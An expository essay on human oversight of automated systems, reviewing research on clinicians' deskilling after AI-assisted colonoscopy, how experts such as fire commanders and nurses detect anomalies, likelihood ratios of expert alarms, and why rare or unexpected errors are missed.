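Automation can take away the practice that built an overseer's skill. If the AI handles the routine cases, the person makes fewer unaided judgements. As the AI improves, they also get less practice at catching its errors. If it fails on one case in 1,000, an overseer must review about 119,000 cases to see 119 failures.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how using AI affects doctors' skill at colonoscopy, in which they inspect the large bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced an AI for spotting growths in late 2021. It was active only on some days, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with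 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the difference remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and become less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using such a system.

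The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients before and after may have differed in ways the analysis did not capture, and that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

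Two other results from the study also call for caution. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations they did with the AI, although an earlier randomised trial had found that the same device increased detection by about 20%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive in every examination. Unaided detection also fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The doctors averaged 34 later unaided examinations each, too few to show reliably whose skill had changed.

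van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors may pay less attention to spotting growths and more to exposing the whole bowel surface, for instance. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills that people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

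Two 2026 studies did not find the same decline, though neither is an exact replication. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

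| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations. However, the Norwegian results don't rule out a real loss among experienced doctors, because the confidence interval for that group includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%. The AI also did not improve these doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much.

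The other study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the Polish one because doctors at a Japanese hospital used AI in half the examination rooms and worked without it in the rest. Unaided detection did not decline across 4,712 matched patients between 2021 and 2023. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve naturally over three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

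The evidence that AI use erodes clinical skill is therefore thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. But an assessor should not assume that a track record from before the AI was introduced still holds. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately with and without the AI, and scheduling regular practice without it. That may not be enough, because the Polish doctors were doing almost half of their examinations unaided when their detection rate fell.

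New staff may find more with an AI's help without learning to find more on their own. Pedersen and colleagues expected the less experienced doctors, who found more growths with the AI, to keep that improvement without it, but almost none of it remained once the analysis accounted for which doctor had done each examination.

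## How experienced people notice that something does not fit

A track record shows how well a person judges the kinds of cases it includes. An overseer will also face other kinds of cases, and the organisation then relies on the overseer to at least notice that something is wrong. To study how people do this, psychologists have mainly interviewed firefighters and nurses about incidents they remember.

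### The recognition-primed decision model

In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, a person recognises a situation as typical, takes the first workable action that comes to mind and tests it by imagining it carried out. Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, illustrate this with a fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander saw no smoke from the front, then found flames climbing a laundry chute from the basement. He recognised a fire in a vertical shaft that was just getting started, and this gave him four things:

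- a plausible goal, which was to put the fire out before it got out of control
- a relevant cue to look for, which was how far the fire had climbed
- an expectation that his crews could get above it in time
- a typical action, which was to send hoses to the first and second floors.

The expectation also let him find out that he was wrong. His crews reported that the fire had already passed the second floor. He returned to the front of the building, saw smoke from under the eaves, and realised the fire had reached the top floor and was spreading along it. He stopped trying to put it out, called for more crews and ordered a search for residents. Everyone got out, although the building was gutted.

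Mental simulation means imagining an action before taking it. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a commander who did this several times in less than a minute, without ever comparing two options side by side. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a highway sign while two of his crew held on to her. He rejected the standard harness because it fastens from the front and she was face down, and he rejected a rescue strap for the same reason. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. It fastens from behind, and he ordered his crew to use it.

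The belt was too big for the woman because it is made to fit over a firefighter's coat. She slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope. People who mentally simulate an action find only the problems they think to imagine, so the method is probably less reliable for an action they have never tried.

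Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, distinguishes three variants of the model:

1. **Simple match.** The person recognises the situation and carries out the typical action. Klein thinks this is probably the most common variant.
2. **Diagnosing the situation.** The person is unsure what is happening, perhaps because something has violated an expectation. They try to build a story that explains all the information. If several stories are possible, they look for the most consistent and plausible one.
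3. **Evaluating an action.** The person understands the situation but imagines the action before taking it. If they foresee a problem, they modify the action or move on to the next most typical one.

The second variant is the most relevant to oversight because it can start with an anomaly. The 1993 version of the model did not treat diagnosis as a separate variant and included reassessment only in its most complex form.

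Klein and three colleagues tested whether the first option that comes to mind is usually a good one. They showed four chess positions to 16 skilled players and recorded the first move each player mentioned. Grandmasters had judged 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%) acceptable, and 41 of the players' 64 first moves (64%) were among those 20. This is good evidence that recognition produces sensible options in a familiar activity, but it does not show whether the players would notice if something about the game had changed.

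### What the fire commanders reported

The model came from interviews in 1985 with 26 fire commanders, who averaged 23 years' experience. Klein and colleagues asked them about challenging, non-routine incidents and identified 156 decision points, where the commander could have taken more than one course of action. In over 80% of these, the commander recognised a typical situation and knew what to do. In less than 12%, there was evidence that the commander had compared options. Most of the decisions took less than a minute.

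The finding contradicted the researchers' expectation that commanders would compare two options at a time. But later studies found lower rates of recognition than the original figure, which included many routine choices. When Klein and colleagues counted only the non-routine command decisions in such incidents, the rate was 58% for expert commanders and 46% for novices.

The incidents in the 1985 study were unusual but mostly not unprecedented. A commander might describe a fire as the hardest of the year and still recognise most of what happened in it. The exception was a fire at an oil pumping station, which the researchers counted separately.

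| How the commander decided | Other incidents (134 decisions) | Pumping station (22 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a typical situation | 117 (87%) | 10 (45%) |
| Compared options | 10 (7%) | 8 (36%) |
| Had to construct a new option | 7 (5%) | 4 (18%) |

A tank ruptured in midwinter, and the burning oil sent up flames more than 50 feet high. The fire companies that came from six small towns had no water at the site and very little foam, and none of them had seen anything like it. According to Klein and colleagues, the chiefs were reduced to the level of novices. They struggled for two days to work out what to do and spent the third day just planning. They contained the fire after a week, largely because they brought in consultants who had experience with fires that size and immediately saw what to do.

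The chiefs easily noticed that this fire was abnormal, but they still had to work out how to fight it. This is only one fire, and the chiefs may have compared more options partly because they were deciding as a group. Still, it is a reason not to assume that long experience of ordinary emergencies prepares someone to take over in an extraordinary one.

The study contains much less evidence about how people notice anomalies. Only three of the 156 decision points began with a mismatch between the situation and what the commander expected. In one, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was getting very hot yet was strangely quiet. He did not understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire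 was in the basement, which he had not suspected.

The officer credited a "sixth sense". The researchers think he noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not go together as they normally do. Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from one man's memory of a frightening event.

The study examined how commanders made decisions, not whether the decisions were right, and the researchers found errors of judgement in some incidents. They did not formally check whether different people would classify the decisions the same way. They offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

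### Two nurses and one infant

*Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) is mainly about noticing. It uses the term "problem detection" for the point at which someone first starts to worry that things are going wrong and that they may have to act. The researchers reviewed more than 1,000 incidents from earlier interviews and conducted eight new interviews with wildland firefighters and surgeons.

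The most detailed earlier account was a model Cowan published in 1986. In this model, discrepancies build up between what a person observes and what they want. Once the discrepancies pass a threshold, the person notices them and decides whether they amount to a problem.

Klein and colleagues argue against this model using the case of an infant who was developing sepsis in a neonatal intensive care unit. The infant was in the care of a trainee who had almost finished her orientation. The experienced nurse supervising her walked past and saw that the infant's colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. She stopped to look more closely. The chart showed an unstable temperature, and his heel was still bleeding from a blood test several minutes earlier. The trainee said that the baby seemed sleepy. The experienced nurse fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics at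 once.

The trainee had access to the same signs that made the experienced nurse think the baby was getting sick. The trainee had even noticed his temperature falling over four readings in a row, but she thought he was getting cold and turned up the heat in the incubator.

Klein and colleagues give several reasons for rejecting Cowan's model:

- A person has to recognise a sign as a discrepancy before it can be added to a total, and this is often the hardest part. The trainee could probably see the baby's skin perfectly well, but its colour meant nothing to her.
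- The discrepancy that matters is usually between what a person observes and what they expected, not what they wanted.
- Small discrepancies may not add up. A person who has explained away several of them may become more committed to their first reading, until something forces them to abandon it all at once.

They say that none of the cases they studied fitted a pattern of gradual accumulation. But they deliberately concentrated on cases with subtle rather than obvious signs, so their sample can't show how common accumulation is. Even the nurse's story could be read as accumulation. Her first glance made her suspicious, but she checked the chart and the heel before she called the doctor, and what she found there may have convinced her.

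### How a frame decides what counts as data

Klein and his colleagues explain the difference between the nurses with the data/frame account of sensemaking, the effort to understand events. A frame is a story or other mental structure that accounts for the available data and guides the search for more. People use data to construct a frame, but the frame also determines what they treat as data. A slowly bleeding heel is evidence to someone who suspects sepsis but irrelevant to someone who thinks the baby is cold.

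A person can elaborate a frame by adding detail, question it, preserve it by explaining away whatever does not fit, compare it with other frames, or replace it. On this account, detecting a problem means starting to question the current frame. A person may do so because of a striking contradiction, a build-up of small discrepancies, or a single subtle sign whose meaning they understand.

Preserving a frame is sometimes right. In another of the nurses' stories, a large newborn was pale, sweating and shaking, and looked to the nurse like a baby with low blood sugar. A quick test showed a level between 45 and 90, which was not critical. She repeated the test several times, still assuming that the strips were faulty or that she had made a mistake. Finally she asked the laboratory to measure it properly, and the result was 25, which is very low.

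People hope an overseer will do this when an instrument is wrong. But the nurse did it by explaining away repeated evidence against her first impression, as people also do when they fixate on a wrong one. Her account gives no way to tell her persistence from fixation before the laboratory result arrived. Her persistence was useful because she sought an independent measurement.

In the data/frame account, a person seems to need the right frame to see that a sign matters, but also needs the sign to find that frame. Klein and colleagues suggest that in subtle cases, noticing the sign and reframing the situation may be a single act. This may match experience, but it makes the account hard to test, because if an expert misses a sign, one can always say that they lacked the right frame. An assessor therefore needs to find out before the test which frames a person has.

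### Noticing something nobody has seen before

The experienced nurse and the officer in the burning house seem to have noticed trouble in different ways. The nurse had seen babies develop sepsis, so she recognised an abnormality she already knew. The officer knew how a house fire normally behaves when water hits it and noticed that this one behaved differently, but he did not recognise it as a basement fire.

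People can detect a case that nobody has seen before by noticing that it violates their expectations, provided that they know the normal case well and the new case departs from it in some way they can observe. Recognising known abnormalities does not help with such a case. If a new kind of failure looks normal, even an experienced person will not notice it.

Experts may also notice only fairly large departures from what they expect. The trainee missed subtle signs of sepsis because she had no alternative explanation that would have made sense of them, and an expert facing an unprecedented problem is in the same position. Intense heat in a quiet house is much harder to ignore than slightly mottled skin. A few anecdotes can't establish how large the departure must be, but an assessor should be more doubtful that overseers will notice a problem that is both new and subtle.

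Good expectations are often specific. A commander at a plastics factory fire expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were reaching the source. When the smoke did not change, he concluded that the fire was deeper inside the building. Expectations also let people notice when something fails to happen. For example, a naval commander doubted a report of a missile because no other ship had mentioned one.

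A person who does not know what is normal may raise too many alarms. At the same factory, firefighters reported that the roof felt spongy, which can mean that it is about to collapse. The commander went up to check, because any roof can feel spongy to inexperienced people. He found that this one was spongy and ordered everyone off it.

Overseers therefore need to know what to expect from the specific thing they are watching, as Kahneman and Klein's skyscraper example suggests. A nurse may know very well what to expect from infants but have no idea what to expect from a newly installed AI system. She may notice that a baby looks ill when its risk score is low, but if she sees only the scores, she has no basis for finding one of them strange.

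### Whether an overseer has the same cues

The successful nurses could see their patients. If the nurse with the shaking newborn had been watching test results on a screen, a reading between 45 and 90 would have given her no reason for concern. Surgeons who operate through small incisions with a camera and long instruments told Klein and colleagues they missed the feel they get in open surgery. Someone who moves from doing a job to supervising a machine that does it may lose cues in the same way, including some they never knew they were using.

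Overseers also need to understand the instruments they rely on. In a nuclear power plant, some equipment is always broken or under repair, so operators have to know which readings to discount. A skilled operator knows when a system gives misleading readings, whereas a novice may trust everything it shows until a bad experience, then stop trusting it at all.

An overseer may also have no expectation for the machine to violate. In a 2001 simulator study by Olson and Sarter, airline pilots had to accept or reject recommendations from an automated system. The pilots often failed to detect recommendations that conflicted with safe operation, because they could not anticipate how these would affect the aircraft's later configuration. Klein and colleagues hypothesize that people who receive a computer's assessment of a situation will be slower to spot early signs of trouble than people who must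 form their own. If they are right, overseers should form their own view of a case before they see the AI's answer.

Attitude also seems to matter. In about half of the neonatal incidents, the nurses were already alert and looking for trouble. Skilled weather forecasters start work by searching for the "problem of the day", the unsettled part of the weather that they will need to watch. Someone who watches a system that is nearly always right will probably find it hard to keep searching this actively.

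A correct alarm is useless if nobody acts on it. One nurse noticed fine tremors on one side of a very premature infant and told the charge nurse that she thought he was having seizures. The doctors disagreed. The tremors grew stronger the next night, and the baby's oxygen level fell each time they occurred. She didn't persuade a doctor to order tests until the third night, and they showed a severe bleed. An overseer needs the authority to stop the system or get a second opinion before they can say exactly what is wrong.

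### Finding out which cues an expert uses

Experts often can't list their cues when someone asks directly. The critical decision method is an interview technique that tries to uncover them through a real incident. It grew out of the fire commander study, and Klein and colleagues describe the main steps:

1. The expert gives a brief account of a challenging incident from their own experience.
2. The interviewer goes through it again with them and builds a timeline.
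3. Together they identify the key judgements and decisions, and what information the expert had at each one.
4. The interviewer asks further questions, including hypothetical ones, to explore how the expert was thinking.

Interviewers ask what the person saw, heard and knew at a particular moment. They avoid asking why the person made a decision, because that invites people to invent reasons. The method is slow. In the fire study, interviews generally took about two hours, and the researchers then spent three to seven hours coding each incident.

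Militello (1995) used the method in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* to study how nurses detect necrotising enterocolitis, a life-threatening bowel disease of newborns. The early signs, which include a swelling belly and traces of blood in the stool, are hard to interpret because nearly every infant in intensive care shows some of them at some point. Nursing textbooks often listed the signs without separating early from late ones.

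Militello interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and five with one to three years in intensive care. The nurses judged each sign against what was normal for that particular baby, and looked in the chart for an innocent explanation. They also knew what should appear next if the disease was really developing. From their accounts, Militello put together a rough guide:

| What the nurse sees | What she usually does |
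|---|---|
| One or two early signs in the gut | Begins to suspect the disease and watches for more signs |
| Two or more early gut signs, plus signs of infection | Usually tells a doctor or the charge nurse |
| Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured belly | Calls a doctor immediately |

This guide somewhat resembles the accumulation that Klein and colleagues rejected, although it also matters which signs occur together. Militello found few differences between the two groups of nurses. Even the less experienced group had been nursing for at least two years, which may be enough time to learn these strategies. The study could also have missed real differences, because that group had only five nurses.

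The method is still in use. *Decision-centered design of a clinical decision support system* describes interviews used to compare how emergency doctors and specialists in congenital heart disease gather and interpret information about acutely ill children. Such comparisons can reveal cues that the less specialised group does not use.

However, the method produces a list of cues that experts remember using, which may differ from the cues they used. People forget, and they may make their account neater once they know the outcome. An expert may also have relied on a cue that has no value, as the typhoid doctor did.

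The choice of incidents is also a problem, because people are more likely to remember and retell the time they evacuated a building just before the floor collapsed than the times they evacuated and nothing happened. Militello asked nurses for incidents in which they had wrongly suspected the disease or missed it, but did not report how often either occurred. Such errors may be common in neonatal care. *Clinical Risk Factors for Early-Onset Sepsis in Neonates* cites studies in which only about 9% of blood cultures were positive and another that found 30–40%, although a negative culture does not prove that an infant was well.

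An assessor can still use the interviews to find possible cues, then check them against the records of both the infants who became ill and those who stayed well. If a cue passes this check, it is worth finding out whether someone at the overseer's own workstation could observe it.

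## Measuring how often an expert's alarm is right

The incidents that experts recall in interviews cannot show how often their alarms are right. That takes a count of all four possible outcomes:

| | Something is wrong | Nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The expert raises an alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| The expert does not | Miss | Correct rejection |

Stories of good hunches come almost entirely from the top left cell, and some misses go unreported because nobody survives to describe them. A systematic review, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, found only retrospective studies and warned that this might have biased the results. To fill in all four cells, researchers have to record the expert's judgement on every case before anyone knows the outcome, then follow up all the cases, including those that didn't worry the expert.

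The hit rate is the share of cases with a problem in which the expert raises an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of cases without a problem in which they raise one. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, or how many times as likely an alarm is when there is a problem as when there isn't. If the ratio is 1, an alarm is equally likely either way, so it gives no information about whether there is a problem.

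### From a likelihood ratio to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is right:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

Suppose 1 case in 500 is wrong, so the odds are 1 to 499, and the expert's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 25. After an alarm, the odds that the case is wrong are 25 to 499, a probability of 25/524, or just under 5%. There are about 20 false alarms for each true one.

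If 20 of 10,000 cases are wrong, an expert with a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 2% catches 10 of them and raises about 200 false alarms among the 9,980 sound cases. This expert is skilled, since a case that raises an alarm is about 24 times as likely to be wrong as a case picked at random. Most of the alarms are still false, because sound cases far outnumber wrong ones.

Whether 20 false alarms for each true one are too many depends on what people do in response. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if the harm prevented when it is true is more than 20 times the harm done when it is false. A second examination of a sick child easily meets that standard, but an irreversible action might not. A quick check can come between the alarm and the action. If a second expert with the same likelihood ratio also raises an alarm, and makes mistakes independently of the first, the odds that the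 alarm is right rise to 625 to 499, a probability of about 56%. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both looked at the same misleading screen, because their mistakes are then not independent.

The ratio also depends on how readily a person speaks up. Suppose that the strength of the warning signs follows a bell curve, and that the curve for troubled cases lies two standard deviations above the curve for sound ones. The same expert, with the same ability to tell the cases apart, could then produce any of these results in 10,000 cases of which 20 are wrong:

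| Threshold for raising an alarm | Troubled cases caught | False alarms | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 of 20 | 1,584 | 5 |
| Medium | 10 of 20 | 227 | 22 |
| High | 3 of 20 | 13 | 118 |

The most impressive ratio belongs to the person who misses almost everything. An assessor therefore needs the hit rate as well.

### Doctors' gut feelings about sick children

The Bayes example is close to a real measurement. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) studied 3,890 children with an acute illness who saw a family doctor or community paediatrician in Flanders. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the doctor recorded whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness, and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why.

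The examination was reassuring for 3,369 children, but six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with two of those six and with 44 of the children who turned out to be fine. The likelihood ratio was 25.5, and 4.4% of the alarms were right. Acting on every gut feeling could have caught two of the missed cases, but not the other four.

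The result is very imprecise because it depends on two children. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 7.9 to 82, and if the doctors had felt uneasy about only one of the six, the ratio would have been about 13. More experienced doctors had such feelings less often, and their feelings were no more accurate. The strongest contextual influence on these feelings was a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones. The doctors' intuition therefore came partly from an anomaly the parent had noticed, which a doctor who saw only the child's test results would have missed.

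A larger English study did not replicate the finding. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children with a cough and a respiratory infection. Clinicians reported a gut feeling for 20% of them. Of the 78 children admitted to hospital within 30 days, clinicians had reported a gut feeling for 30, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The link disappeared once the analysis accounted for wheezing, laboured breathing and other recorded factors.

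Turnbull and colleagues suspect that their clinicians understood "gut feeling" broadly, to mean that a child was significantly ill. A looser definition would explain the extra false alarms, but clinicians using it should also have caught many more of the sick children, and the hit rate was only 38%, compared with 33% in Flanders. Turnbull and colleagues also tried a narrower definition, counting only gut feelings about children who did not seem very ill, and again found no clear association with admission. However, the two studies measured different outcomes. Many of the English admissions were for conditions such as croup or viral wheeze, and a doctor may be able to sense a dangerous infection but not predict those.

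Results from hospitals are also weaker than the Flemish result. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019) studied 162 feverish children in an emergency department in Riga and found a likelihood ratio of 3.1. The ratio was 4.9 for certified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees, but the confidence intervals overlap.

| Setting | Children with the outcome | Likelihood ratio | Alarms that were right |
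|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders, after a reassuring examination | 0.2% | 25.5 | 4% |
| England, children with a cough | 0.9% | 1.9 | 2% |
| Riga, emergency department | 28% | 3.1 | 55% |

An alarm from the Riga doctors was much weaker evidence than one from the Flemish doctors, but the Riga alarms were right far more often because serious infection was common among the children seen there. An organisation therefore knows little about its expert if it knows only that more than half of the expert's alarms are justified.

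An alarm may also add less once somebody has already screened the cases. In *Impact of parental and healthcare professional concern on the diagnosis of pediatric sepsis*, Sever, Schlapbach and colleagues (2023) asked staff at two Australian hospitals how worried they were about 492 children being evaluated for possible sepsis. When a randomly chosen child with sepsis was compared with a randomly chosen child without it, doctors had a 63% chance of being more worried about the child with sepsis, and nurses had a 57% chance. Guessing would give 50%. A model using six basic facts, such as age and heart rate, scored 70% on the same measure for the children the doctors rated, and adding the doctors' concern raised this only to 72%. But many of these children were in the study because somebody was already worried about them. An AI that screens cases before a person sees them could have the same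 effect, by removing the cases where the person's alarm would have been most useful.

### Nurses' worry about deteriorating patients

Nurses spend more time with each patient than doctors do, and they soon learn whether a patient got worse. For *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues asked nurses on four adult wards at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and whenever their level of worry changed. The researchers collected ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts.

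A patient's baseline risk of needing transfer to intensive care was 0.15% per day. The likelihood ratio for transfer within 24 hours was 17.8 after a rating of 3 or 4, and 40.4 after a rating of 4. These ratios are more precise than the Flemish one, but the risk still rose only to 2.6% after a rating of 3 or 4, and to 5.8% after a rating of 4.

By another standard, the nurses were usually right. Reviewers who did not know the ratings examined 492 cases that nurses had flagged as possible deteriorations. In 77% of them, the reviewers agreed that the patient was getting significantly worse and needed a doctor at the bedside. The figure was 68% for nurses in their first year and 79% for the rest. The alarms were therefore right 77% of the time or less than 6% of the time, depending on what the nurse was supposed to detect, so an assessor has to settle that before counting.

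Intensive care transfers are an awkward test of the nurses' worry, because nurses who gave a rating of 3 or 4 nearly always called a doctor or other clinician. Those calls may have led to transfers that would not otherwise have happened. They may also have led to treatment that made a transfer unnecessary, so that a correct alarm counted as false.

*Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale with the National Early Warning Score* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024) compared nurses' intuition at a Belgian hospital with a standard score calculated from vital signs. The nurses rated nine signs, including a change in skin colour and a staring gaze. Within 24 hours, ten of the 313 patients died, needed an urgent resuscitation call or had an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

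| | Events caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses' intuition scale | 9 of 10 | 22 |
| Vital signs score | 3 of 10 | 8 |

The scale caught more events but also raised more false alarms. Haegdorens and colleagues weighed one against the other using a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = (hits − w × false alarms) / number of patients

Here *w* is the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of a hit. If a hospital would accept nine false alarms to catch one event, *w* is 1/9. The scale is then worth (9 − 22/9)/313, or 0.021, and the vital signs score is worth (3 − 8/9)/313, or 0.007. The scale was worth more than the vital signs score at every weight considered. If staff were willing to check more than seven patients to find one event, responding when either measure gave a warning was best. With only ten events, however, these results could easily differ in another hospital.

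In *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018), nurses expressed worry on 605 of the 18,727 occasions when a patient's vital signs were normal, but called a doctor only 62 times. More than half of those calls led to necessary treatment. The calls covered only a tenth of the worries, probably including the strongest, so this seemingly good record may not hold for the rest.

Some hospitals now make it easier to act on such concerns. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* explains that under Martha's Rule in the United Kingdom, anyone alarmed about a patient, including a relative, can start an urgent clinical review. Many false alarms are acceptable under a policy like this because an unnecessary review does little harm compared with a missed case of sepsis.

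Software can also use nurses' concern indirectly. *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* (Casey, 2025) describes CONCERN, a system that predicts deterioration from patterns in how nurses document their patients. In a large randomised study, it gave warnings up to 42 hours earlier and was associated with better survival. When a nurse supervises such a system, its warnings partly reflect her own worry, so her agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than if they were independent of her.

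### Radiologists' first impressions

Radiologists who see a mammogram for half a second can tell normal from abnormal images better than chance. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, found this even with mammograms that showed no visible signs of cancer but came from women who later developed it. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse or a first impression* replicated this result. Looking for longer made little difference, and untrained people did no better than chance.

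The signal is therefore real and depends on expertise, but it is unreliable in individuals. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists gave their first impressions of the same images on two occasions. Only 13 met the minimum standard for consistency between their two sets of impressions, and the radiologists agreed poorly with one another.

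When cancer is rare, a first impression can also be better than chance and still usually be wrong. About 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, so if a first impression of abnormality doubled the odds, the chance of cancer would still be only about 1%. Such an impression might be a reason to look again, or one input among several, but it could not justify a diagnosis.

### Missing what is rare and what is unexpected

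In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for particular objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An overseer checking a good AI for errors is also searching for rare targets.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. A test with many errors will therefore probably overstate the share an overseer would catch at work.

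Detection may be much worse for the rarest items. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport security. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players were not trained screeners, but it would be hard to collect so many searches from people doing any job.

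*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to distinguish targets from other items stayed about the same, but they became much more reluctant to report one. They moved towards the bottom row of the threshold table above, with fewer false alarms and more misses. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. The shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

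The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, even though quick feedback is one of the conditions for learning a skilled intuition. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that nothing was there, and people seem to become too ready to give that answer. Inattention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to it, based on an experiment with 60 people.

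Many remedies have failed, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Planting known targets among the real cases does work, and airport security systems do this by projecting fictitious weapons into images of bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that scattering such targets through a letter-search task reduced misses, mainly for real targets that resembled the planted ones. An organisation can plant examples of AI errors it knows about, but this may do little to help people catch a kind of error that nobody has imagined.

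An unexpected object poses a different problem because nobody is searching for it. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the final scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not notice it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. None of the 25 untrained people who did the same task noticed it.

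The radiologists found 55% of the nodules they were asked to look for, compared with 12% for the untrained group. A gorilla is irrelevant to lung cancer, so the experiment does not show that they would miss a large and medically important abnormality. But it does show that people can miss an obvious anomaly when their attention is on something else. Asking people to check an AI's output for a list of known errors could likewise make them miss other anomalies.

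Experts thus miss rare but familiar errors mainly because of their threshold for raising an alarm and where their attention is, and planted cases can both measure and reduce these misses. Unexpected errors are a reason to spend some time looking without a checklist, although the gorilla study did not test that remedy. A new kind of AI failure is likely to be both rare and unexpected, so hit rates measured on familiar errors probably overstate how often experts would catch it.

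### Broken legs and departures from a rule

An overseer who overrides an AI is claiming to have found an exception. Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula does not account for broken legs, because they are too rare to appear in its data, so the person is clearly right to overrule it.

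A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override a formula, because anyone can verify it and it almost certainly changes the evening's plans. Most exceptions people think they have found are less clear. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula identify too many exceptions, so they introduce more errors than they correct.

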